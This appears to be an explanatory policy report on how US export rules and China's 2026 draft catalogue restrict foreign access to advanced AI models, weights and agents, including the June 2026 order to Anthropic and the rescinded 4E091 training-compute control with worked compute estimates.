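# How governments restrict foreign access to advanced AI, and why providers respond with blanket restrictions

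## How AI models reach foreign users and what export law covers

Export controls are laws that limit the goods, software and technical knowledge that people and companies may pass to foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them in a new way when it ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

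The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the American rules on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules are built around shipping goods or handing over documents or know-how, so they are a poor fit for a model that answers questions over the internet. How well they fit depends on whether the foreign user receives the model's weights, uses the model on somebody else's servers, or rents chips to run or train a model.

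### Weights, hosted access and rented chips

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, billions of them in an advanced model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy and needs nothing more from the developer. Sending the weights abroad, as a download or on a disk, exports the model itself. The developer can prevent this by keeping the weights on its own servers, and a government can prevent it by requiring a licence to export them. Once a copy is abroad, neither can practically get it back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so any attempt to stop their export has to come before publication. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, excludes unclassified software and technology that the public can obtain and share without restriction, including files on open websites.

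With hosted access, by contrast, the user sends a request through an app or programming interface, and the provider's servers run the model and return an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Only the prompt and the reply cross the border. Over time, a user can collect enough replies to train another model on them, a practice known as distillation, so some of the model's ability can leave the country even if its weights do not. But the provider can close an account or refuse a whole country at any time, and a government that wants to stop access has to work through the provider.

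Export law may not cover hosted access, though. BIS found in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and BIS (2014) returned to that finding when asked about online stores whose customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2014), this is because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. But a provider may well be exporting if it sends a controlled program or manual abroad so that a customer can use the service, as another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), noted. The firm also cautioned that such opinions are limited to the facts the applicant described, and neither the 2009 nor the 2014 opinion concerned a chatbot that could find security flaws in software. Rozenshtein considers it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export at all, though he allows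 that some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology.

The question of whether a cloud provider must ask about a customer's nationality is just as old, and was part of the request that BIS answered in 2009. The EAR impose no duties on a service outside their scope, so while the old reading held, providers had no reason under export law to build a system for checking nationality.

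A user who rents chips may never deal with an American AI developer. A company in a restricted country can hire processors in a data centre elsewhere, run an open-weight model or its own training code on them, and download the results, which may include the weights of a finished model. The chips stay in the data centre, and only data and code move over the network. The data-centre operator can refuse the customer, and the chip seller can refuse the operator beforehand, but a model developer cannot block the rental. In November, BIS (2026) acknowledged that customers could reach advanced American computing power through data centres outside restricted countries, and it issued a rule on the practice. The rule requires a licence for chips destined for data centres that serve certain customers, but it does not restrict the rental itself.

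### From "subject to the EAR" to a licence

An exporter applies the EAR in two steps, which are easily confused. The first is to determine jurisdiction. An item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States or is of US origin, wherever it is now, so even an office chair in Ohio qualifies. Some foreign-made items are also subject to the EAR, either because controlled US content makes up more than a set share of their value (10 or 25 percent, depending on the destination, and any amount for a few items) or because they were made with certain US technology. "Item" covers commodities, software and technology, and BIS defines technology as the information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair something.

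That alone doesn't require the chair's owner to do anything. The owner needs a licence, which is BIS's authorisation to go ahead, only if another part of the rules requires one. According to BIS (2024), this depends on the item's control status, the destination, the end use and the end user. An advanced chip may need a licence for China but not for Canada. The chair needs no licence for most buyers in any country, but BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires one if the seller knows it is going to the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

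A company that goes ahead without a required licence risks administrative or criminal penalties. Where a rule depends on what the exporter knew, BIS treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and it infers that awareness when the exporter wilfully avoids the facts. A provider is therefore unlikely to protect itself by choosing not to learn who its customers are.

The licence authorises a movement, and BIS distinguishes several kinds. An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including an email or a laptop in hand luggage. A reexport moves an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the end user or end use within a single foreign country, as when a data-centre company in Malaysia sells its servers to another firm there. Sending or storing unclassified software or technology abroad is not an export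 if strong end-to-end encryption protects it, no third party gets the means to decrypt it, and the owner does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China.

BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) define a deemed export as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. BIS treats the release as an export to that person's country. The definition covers source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read, but not object code, the form that a computer executes. A release happens when an inspection reveals the technology or code, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. Handing over a password also needs authorisation if the person doing so knows that it will lead to a release without the required licence. BIS gives a practical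 reason for these rules in its *Deemed Export FAQs*, which is that nothing discloses sensitive know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory. The FAQs date from before 2013 but agree with the current rules on the points used here.

The same idea applies abroad, where it is called deemed reexport. BIS's *Deemed exports* gives the example of a firm in one country that receives controlled American technology and employs someone from a second country who needs it for the job. Before sharing the technology with that employee, the firm must obtain any licence that a transfer to the second country would require. For AI, the clearest candidate for a deemed export is giving a foreign engineer at an American developer direct access to the model's weights. Rozenshtein observes that a control on weights alone would apply to such employees but not to ordinary users of a hosted model.

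BIS makes most of these requirements public. It can also impose one privately by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for specified transactions. The letter sets out the items or activities covered, the policy by which BIS will judge applications, and how to apply. It binds only the recipient but takes effect immediately. Under the general provisions on end uses and end users, BIS requires the company to halt even a shipment or transmission already on its way. The letter imposes a licence requirement rather than a ban, but the difference can be small because BIS reviews applications under some letters, including those about military intelligence, with a presumption of denial.

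BIS had used such letters fairly regularly before 2026, mostly to stop sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the letters often preceded public restrictions, and calls the breadth of the June order to Anthropic unprecedented. A chip company that receives a letter about a named buyer can check the contract and delivery address, but a provider of hosted AI may know very little about the people behind its accounts.

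### Location, nationality and ownership

Some restrictions on foreign access depend on where the user is, others on the user's nationality, and others on who owns the user's employer. The same person can therefore be foreign under one restriction and domestic under another.

Whether something is an export ordinarily depends on where the item goes. For a hosted service, the nearest equivalent is where the user connects from, so a German on holiday in Chicago counts as being in the United States and an American in Beijing counts as being in China.

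The deemed export rule treats a release of technology to a foreign person as a transfer to that person's country. BIS defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person, such as a refugee or someone with political asylum. If the person has ties to several foreign countries, the most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines which one counts. In BIS's example, a release to an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain counts as a transfer to Britain, even if the person is visiting Germany or the United States at the time. A licence is needed only if exporting the same technology to the person's country would require one. The rule therefore treats foreigners differently depending on their country, unlike an order against all foreign nationals.

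Even then, nationality does not always determine whether a release is allowed. Under certain conditions, a company outside the United States that is entitled to hold a technology may release it to its regular employees from third countries. One way to meet these conditions is to screen employees for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries, such as regular travel there, a residence there or a salary from there. An employer can use its personnel records for this screening, but a website has no such records for a stranger who opens an account.

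Some export rules apply to a customer because of who owns it. The chip rule of November 2026 covers data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the same applies when a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The Affiliates Rule concerns the Entity List, BIS's public list of organisations that face special licence requirements. BIS (2025) extended those requirements to any entity that is at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. Their stakes are added together, so holdings of 30 and 25 percent by two listed companies would be enough. The rule is not currently in force. BIS suspended it for one year in November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls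 for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

Employment by a listed organisation can create a licence requirement, independently of ownership. BIS's guidance gives the example of an Indian citizen who joins an American firm's training programme while on sabbatical from a listed Indian organisation. Because the organisation still employs this person, sharing technology with them counts as sharing it with the organisation, and the firm needs a licence even for technology it could otherwise send to India without one. The normal rules apply to former employees of such an organisation.

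A Canadian engineer might live in San Francisco on a work visa and work for a company incorporated in Delaware with a parent company abroad.

Because she is in the United States, a provider that blocks all connections from abroad would not block hers, and a colleague who gives her an ordinary program in object code has not exported it.

By nationality she is foreign. She is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person, so if her employer shows her controlled source code it has made a deemed export to Canada, and it needs a licence if sending the same code to Canada would need one. (For some other parts of the EAR, among them the limits on helping foreign weapons programmes, BIS counts anybody who is in the United States as a "U.S. person". She is then a foreign person and a U.S. person at the same time, under different provisions.)

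The Delaware company is not itself a foreign person, whoever holds its shares, because it is incorporated in the United States. An ultimate parent in Toronto changes nothing, but one in Shanghai makes the company the kind of customer the November chip rule targets. Any effect on the company's rented computing power then falls equally on the engineer and her American colleagues, whatever her nationality.

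An order based on nationality, like the one in June, bars a foreign employee but not the American at the next desk, even though they share an office network and quite possibly a company account. A provider that knows where the account connects from, and even who owns the company, still cannot tell which of them is using the model.

If she got a green card, she would no longer be a foreign person under the EAR. BIS treats "foreign national" as a synonym for "foreign person", so she would not be a foreign national under the regulations either, though she still would be in everyday speech because her only citizenship is Canadian. Harvard Law Review reads the June letter as using the EAR's definition. A provider that used the everyday meaning would turn away permanent residents whom the regulations treat like citizens.

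## Controls on model weights and training-compute thresholds

To control model weights, a government has to decide which models to cover and check who will receive a copy and where it will be stored, but it does not have to identify the people prompting the model. The United States tried this in the last days of the Biden administration with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, although exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Much of it concerned advanced chips, but it also added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of items that need a licence for some or all destinations.

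### What classification 4E091 covered

The heading of 4E091 lists the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". Parameters are any values the model learns in training, including the weights. Operations are the mathematical steps of training, including any fine-tuning after the main run but excluding collecting and curating the data. The entry does not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). China has since used the 10^26 figure in its own draft export limits.

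BIS concentrated on weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Developers often publish the architecture and code, and a competent team can reverse engineer much of the rest, but the model produces meaningless output until it is trained. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips and several months, while a thief can copy the weights with ordinary computer equipment. A thief with the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily than someone with only an account.

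BIS said the rule imposed no new restrictions on access through apps or programming interfaces. It presented this as an advantage, because foreigners could keep using the strongest models while the weights stayed in approved places. A developer needed a licence to give a company in Singapore the weights of a covered model, but not to let that company send prompts to it.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations partly because it thought a lower one would achieve nothing. Models trained with less compute were already on servers around the world, and foreign developers offered their own. Some of those models had shown worrying abilities, but the government's technical experts expected the next generation, trained with around 10^26 operations, to make it significantly easier to threaten national security. BIS gave weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as examples.

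### How to estimate training compute

BIS put a small worked example into the entry's technical notes. Take one layer of a neural network that connects I inputs to O outputs, so that it has N = I × O parameters. When a piece of data passes forward through the layer, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust each parameter, costs twice as much, or 4N. One piece of data therefore takes 6N operations, and D pieces take:

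training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

For a language model, D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training run. N is best read as the number of active parameters, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and the rest add almost no computation. The formula leaves out some smaller operations, so it gives only an estimate.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

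6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This is 20 percent over the threshold, so 4E091 covers the weights unless one of its exclusions applies. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes out differently:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the threshold. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens before the control applied.

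The compute estimate depends on a model's architecture as well as its size. If the trillion-parameter model used only 100 billion of its parameters on each token, the estimate would drop to 1.2 × 10^25 and the weights would not be controlled, although the file would be just as large. Fine-tuning adds to the total and can bring a model under the controls. A model that finishes its main training run at 9.5 × 10^25 operations and then gets 8 × 10^24 of fine-tuning reaches 1.03 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

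An outsider can roughly check the size of a training run from the hardware. If a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 such chips for 100 days, so a company could hardly do one by accident.

### Published weights and weaker closed models

4E091 did not apply to weights that the developer had published, however much computation was used to train them. The exemption follows the EAR's general exclusion for published technology and software, but BIS also gave policy reasons for it. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also cited people who depend on open weights, including safety researchers without the backing of a large laboratory and small companies making translation software.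 BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said that the government would keep monitoring them.

The drawback of publishing weights is that developers cannot later withdraw access to them or see what users do with them. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, made both points in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that BIS cited.

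BIS also let people modify published models. Under the entry, a derived model stayed outside the control unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.)

As a result, the developer of the 1.2 × 10^26 model above would have needed a licence to send the weights to one firm in Singapore, but not to post them on a public website, where that firm and anyone in China could download them. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the policy to guarding a factory whose blueprints are online. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because published weights are the finished product rather than the plans for it. The essay finds no workable fix, since the First Amendment's protection of code as speech makes it hard to forbid publication.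 The loophole probably had limited appeal, though, because a company that makes its money by selling access to a closed model has little reason to give the weights away just to avoid a licence application.

The other exclusion was for closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that anyone who can download the best open model has no incentive to steal a worse closed one. To apply the exclusion, an exporter had to estimate how many operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the most advanced published model, as judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The control did not apply if the exporter's closed model had been trained with fewer operations than that.

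The preamble describes an exemption for less powerful models, but the entry compares amounts of computation. If matching the best open model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 is exempt even if its developer's secret methods have made it better than the open one, while a closed model trained with 4 × 10^26 remains controlled even if its training went badly and it is worse.

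This turned a fixed threshold into a rising one, with 10^26 operations as the floor. BIS added that the number of operations needed "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so that an exempt model would not lose its exemption when someone found a way to train with less compute. How fast the threshold rose would depend on open-weight developers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper proposing a tiered approach to open release, puts their lag behind closed systems at only a few months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also describes them as getting closer to the most capable proprietary systems. With a lag that short, 4E091 would have protected a given closed model for only months.

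Those months may still be useful, since defenders can fix software before attackers get the same tools. But the judgement that open models posed tolerable risks dates from January 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases before users received the updates.

### Foreign-trained models and exempt destinations

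Developers could easily have avoided a control on American weights alone by training abroad, so BIS covered foreign-trained weights through a foreign direct product rule, one of the provisions that extend the EAR to foreign-made items. In effect, BIS treated a data centre as a factory, its advanced chips as major components, and the weights as its product. If the chips were subject to the EAR, so were the weights of any 4E091 model trained on them. The weights remained subject to the EAR even after further training on other chips.

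Under the rule, a French developer that trained a closed model in France on controlled chips, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would have needed American permission to send the weights to a company in Brazil. This was true even if no American had worked on the model and the weights had never been in the United States. The requirement also formally applied to a developer in China that had obtained such chips, but it would have been harder to enforce there.

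The licence requirement applied to every destination, but BIS created a licence exception, a standing permission for exports that meet set conditions. The exception favoured companies from the United States and 18 other places. These were France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

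The location of a company's headquarters mattered more than the location of the server. *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), required the recipient or its ultimate parent to be headquartered in a listed place. The recipient could be anywhere except Macau or a D:5 country, but the weights had to stay in a facility that met BIS's security conditions. An American developer could therefore keep a covered model in its own secure data centre in Singapore, but it needed a licence to give the weights to a Singaporean company. Poland is in the European Union but was not on the list, so a Polish company could not receive the weights under the exception, although a German company's Polish subsidiary could.

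For companies from outside the list, BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. It reasoned that a single diversion could give a hostile group permanent use of the model, and that once one copy had leaked, it would be difficult to stop others.

Foreign employees got easier treatment than foreign companies. The eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* exempts deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed place. An Indian engineer on the permanent staff of an American developer could work directly with the weights, while an Indian company would probably have been refused them.

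Neither the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan nor any other American ally is known to have listed model weights as a controlled item, but the official evidence is thin. According to the eCFR, only the United States maintains its regional stability controls, the group to which 4E091 belongs. That sentence covers items ranging from thermal cameras to spacecraft, however, and is not a survey of foreign law. BIS did not mention any allied counterpart when it explained the weight control. The same part of the code exempts certain foreign exporters of chip-making equipment from the American licence requirement if their own country has equivalent controls. There was no such exemption for weights, so an ally would have gained nothing under this provision by listing them. An allied developer using controlled chips would have been subject to the American control whether or not its own country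 had listed weights.

### Is training compute a good proxy for danger?

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It relied on research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation used in training. It also relied on what it called a general consensus that, for a given architecture, more computation goes with better performance.

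But architectures and training methods change. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model as capable as one that needed 10^26 operations in January 2025 would need 2.5 × 10^25 two years later, and 4E091 would not cover it. BIS recognized another form of this problem when it noted that developers of closed models were getting more out of the same computation through methods they kept secret. It could have lowered the threshold by issuing a new rule, but nothing in the entry lowered it automatically, and the exemption for weaker closed models could only raise it.

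A model can also be dangerous without being capable in general. One of BIS's examples is a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could help people without expertise make a weapon. Such a model can be far smaller than a general chatbot. Regardless of what it could do, it would be a hundred times below the threshold if it took 10^24 operations to train.

BIS partly accounted for distillation. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by another model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training that model too. So if the 3.6 × 10^25 model from earlier learned mostly from the private outputs of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, its total would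 be at least 2.36 × 10^26 and its weights would need a licence.

The ten percent threshold is the weak point, because a developer could train the same model on 15 trillion ordinary tokens and then fine-tune it on 10 billion tokens of the stronger model's answers. Those answers would be less than a tenth of one percent of the training data, so none of the stronger model's operations would count. Yet a comparatively small set of good answers can improve a model considerably, especially at a particular kind of task.

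4E091 counted only the computation that went into making a model's weights, not the computation used to run the model afterward. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a user who lets a model work through a million tokens before answering uses a thousand times as much computation as one who accepts a thousand-token reply from the same model. On difficult problems, the longer attempt often succeeds where the short one fails, and running many attempts in parallel can have a similar effect. A model below the threshold may therefore get results that a bigger model does not if the user lets it run for longer.

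Finally, the figures come from the developer, which alone knows precisely how many tokens it used, how many parameters were active and how much of the data came from another model. BIS let exporters either decide for themselves whether a closed model was weak enough to be exempt, relying on any available official guidance or technical opinions, or ask BIS for a classification. The hardware check described above can expose a gross understatement, but it will not show whether a model used 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations, or whether synthetic data made up nine or eleven percent of its training data.

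The main reply to these objections is that regulators need something they can measure early. According to BIS, developers of advanced models set a "compute budget" at the outset of training. A company can therefore tell whether its weights will need a licence before it pays for the training, and can plan its foreign data centres accordingly. A model's abilities can't be tested until it exists, and even then a poor result may only mean that the testers failed to draw out abilities that users may discover later. People would also disagree about which tests a capability threshold should use and what score is dangerous, whereas two engineers with the same training records should arrive at roughly the same number of operations.

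This is a good argument for using compute to decide which models to examine, but a weaker one for using it to decide who may have them. Once training ends, a developer can test the model before exporting its weights. BIS could hardly claim that capability was unmeasurable, because it relied on benchmarks to identify the best open model. Yet 4E091 used compute to impose a presumption of denial on recipients from most of the world. That is a severe restriction to base on a proxy that BIS itself expected to replace if a better measure emerged.

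### From announcement to formal rescission

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, that it was rescinding the whole rule, so the weight control was never tested in practice. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS promised a replacement and said that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with regulatory requirements and undermined diplomatic relations. These objections concern the framework as a whole and don't address whether 10^26 operations was a sensible threshold for controlling weights.

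The rule stayed on the books long after the agency in charge had publicly disowned it. By mid-May it had drawn 67 public comments, and the official record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed the next step on the regulatory agenda as "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The rescission took a year and a half. On 8 June 2026, the eCFR still required a licence to send 4E091 weights anywhere in the world, and the eCFR of 7 August still contained the exception for companies from listed places. Harvard Law Review, however, treated the classification as already gone that June, and so as unavailable for the order against Anthropic.

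In November, BIS formalised the rescission of the Diffusion Rule, announced in May 2025, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about foreign data centres. In its summary, BIS stated that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" but made no new criticism of the weight control.

The rescission also weakened enforcement by removing the Diffusion Rule's warning to cloud companies. The rule had warned that if a customer with headquarters or an ultimate parent outside the listed places rented computing power to train a 4E091 model, there was a substantial risk that the weights would end up abroad without a licence, and the cloud company might share the blame. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes the warning as an attempt to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent what they were not allowed to buy, and concludes that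 the rescission appeared to reopen it.

The EAR's rules on end users and end uses still apply to unpublished American weights, including those of models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

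## China's draft export limits on models and agents

On 16 October 2026, a few weeks before BIS formally dropped its control on model weights, China proposed its own. In Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment. The announcement also created a duty to register certain exports, effective immediately.

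### A draft catalogue and a duty already in force

Companies may not export technologies the catalogue lists as prohibited, and they need a licence to export those it lists as restricted. The draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. The commerce ministry calls the changes routine, because it has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and says they are not aimed at any particular country.

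China does not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, three weeks after the comment period closed. Until one takes effect, the new bans and licence requirements remain proposals, and companies only have to register.

Before exporting any technology listed in the announcement's annex, a company must register the transaction in the ministry's online system, giving the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, purpose, and expected value. This applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, when it licenses a technology in China for use abroad, and when a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of a technology in China. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October must also be registered, so a company that signed a licensing deal in September and was still handing over the model in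 late October had to register it.

The ministry explained the draft in a question-and-answer statement, which CCTV News published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministry said registration would show the demand for exporting these technologies and help guard against risks. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

Companies register by submitting a filing, not by applying for permission. As the announcement is literally worded, a company exporting a technology from the proposed prohibited tier has to do no more than one exporting a restricted technology. In practice, few companies would want to tell the ministry that they were about to export a technology it planned to ban.

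### Three tests for a restricted model

The thresholds are in the annex. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine South Reviews, goes through them in detail. A large model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the same figure as in the abandoned American rule
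- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Because one condition is enough, a model can be far below the compute threshold and still need a licence. Take a model with 2 trillion parameters that uses only 50 billion of them on each token, and suppose its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the training compute is

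6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

This is less than a tenth of 10^26. The developer would need about 333 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold, but the model's size already makes it restricted. The American rule, which had no size test, would have left its weights alone. (Rong gives the size threshold as "at least" 2 trillion. A post by a state-affiliated account describes it as "more than" 2 trillion, which would leave this particular model just outside.)

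A model can also be restricted for its compute while falling short of the size threshold. A model with 500 billion parameters, all of them active, is only a quarter of the threshold size, but training it on 40 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is enough to restrict it.

The size test is much easier to check than the compute test. Anyone who holds the weights can count the parameters, but only the developer knows exactly how much compute was used to train the model. However, size is a poor measure of how good a model is. A badly trained model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence, while a better one with 1.9 trillion might not. A developer can also design its next model to stay below the threshold.

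The ranking is presumably meant to catch efficiently trained models that a compute threshold misses. For example, training a model with 300 billion parameters, 30 billion of them active, on 30 trillion tokens takes only 5.4 × 10^24 operations. That model is small by both measures, but it is still restricted if it is one of the ten most capable in the world.

It is hard to determine which models are in the top ten. Rong does not specify a ranking, and a model can rank fourth at programming and fifteenth at general conversation. Developers also cannot know while planning a model whether it will be in the top ten, because that depends on what everyone else releases. Five new American models could push an unchanged Chinese model out of the top ten and free it from this test. Companies would need to know which day's ranking counts and whether three versions of one model take up three places.

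Rong applies the thresholds to models already on the market. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, too few for the size test, but Rong places it in the global top ten. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, but the others have published versions, which the draft exempts.

The draft also restricts any model, regardless of size, that its developer trained on China's "important data" and then put into service.

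### Limits on agents and outright bans

An agent is a system that uses a model to plan and carry out a task in several steps, often using other software. The draft controls agents separately from the models inside them. According to Rong, an agent technology is restricted if it meets every figure in any one row below.

| Ability | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning on its own | Breaks a task into a chain of 20 or more subtasks | At least 80% accuracy in dividing the task and 90% success on the subtasks |
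| Working with other agents | 60 or more agents at once | Takes at most twice as long as a single agent, with at least 85% consistency |
| Using tools | 200 or more third-party tools | At least 90% accuracy in choosing a tool and 90% success when combining three or more |

These figures depend heavily on the tasks. An agent may complete 95 percent of its subtasks when booking travel and 60 percent when repairing a large program. Unless the ministries specify a test, a company could honestly report either number. Rong expects the draft limits to cover the office agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if the companies transfer or install them abroad.

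A second set of conditions concerns fast decisions in changing situations, and it covers an agent only if the agent meets all of them. The agent must plan at least 20 steps deep or run at least ten agents at once, control at least ten units with a delay of at most 200 milliseconds, and beat 90 percent of humans on standard game benchmarks. Rong connects these conditions with military uses, but notes that they may also cover the technology behind programs that play *StarCraft II* and *Honor of Kings*. A studio could still sell its game abroad, but might need a licence to sell the decision-making engine.

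An agent technology is prohibited rather than restricted if it performs at this high level and is designed specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. A company might therefore be able to export planning software for office use under a licence, but not a version of the same software built for the army.

The draft also prohibits the export of models trained on "core data" and then put into service. China's Data Security Law of 2021 uses this term for data that concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. Because this definition is broad, a developer that has collected trillions of tokens may find it hard to show that none of them are core data. Misclassifying the data has serious consequences, since a developer must apply for a licence to export a model trained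 on "important data" but cannot export one trained on core data at all.

Some of the listed techniques are dangerous in themselves. The ministry would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, which it says could help attackers damage critical infrastructure or get past security systems. It would restrict but not prohibit exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws, perhaps because defenders need to find the same flaws to fix them.

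The 23 entries also cover hardware. Rong lists chip design and the technology for linking and managing clusters of 10,000 or more accelerator cards. Companies could still export finished chips, because the ministry's controls don't cover products made with a listed technology.

### Service is allowed, transfer needs permission

The general test in the ministry's statement is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Under the draft, a Chinese company exports a restricted model if it deploys the model locally abroad, but not if it lets foreigners use the model through programming interfaces, apps, websites or online software subscriptions. The American government took the opposite position on online access in its June order to Anthropic.

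Suppose a bank in Singapore wants to use a restricted, unpublished model from Alibaba. If the bank sends its questions to Alibaba's servers in China, Alibaba needs no licence. If Alibaba copies the weights to its own data centre in Singapore and serves the bank from there, it is exporting the model, but it can use an "automatic" licence, which the ministry says it will grant almost as soon as Alibaba files. If the bank wants the weights on its own servers, Alibaba has to apply for an ordinary licence.

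The middle case reflects who controls the copy of the model. Alibaba can still monitor the model's use in its own data centre and shut it off, and the ministry describes the risk there as relatively controllable. It is less clear what happens when a Chinese company rents servers from an American cloud provider, because the ministry's examples are a company's "own cloud" overseas and computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves. A rented server only partly fits either description.

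The ministry places "lightweight" local deployment on customers' own devices outside the controls. This is hard to reconcile with the general test, because a model on a phone in Jakarta has left China. The ministry probably means reduced versions of large models, since a model with 2 trillion parameters will not fit on a phone, but it does not say how small they must be.

The statement's answer on hosted access also mentions only restricted models. It does not settle whether foreigners may query a model on servers in China if the model was trained on core data and the company may never send it abroad, so a cautious provider might block them.

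For ordinary commercial models, though, the draft gives providers no reason to check who their users are. Alibaba does not need to know a user's nationality or who owns the bank. The three named triggers for registration also include nothing like the American deemed export rule, so a foreign engineer who works with restricted weights in Beijing does not trigger registration merely by being foreign. Alibaba needs to identify recipients only when it hands over technology, and by then it normally has a contract with them.

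This approach stops foreigners from taking the model, but it does little to stop them from using it for harm or distilling it, because the draft treats neither as an export of the model. The ministry's stated worry about attacks on critical infrastructure also seems to apply to a hosted model with strong hacking abilities.

The draft makes more sense as a way to keep companies and their know-how in China. Rong traces the draft partly to Manus, an AI agent whose Chinese developer moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks, barred the purchase in April 2026 and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

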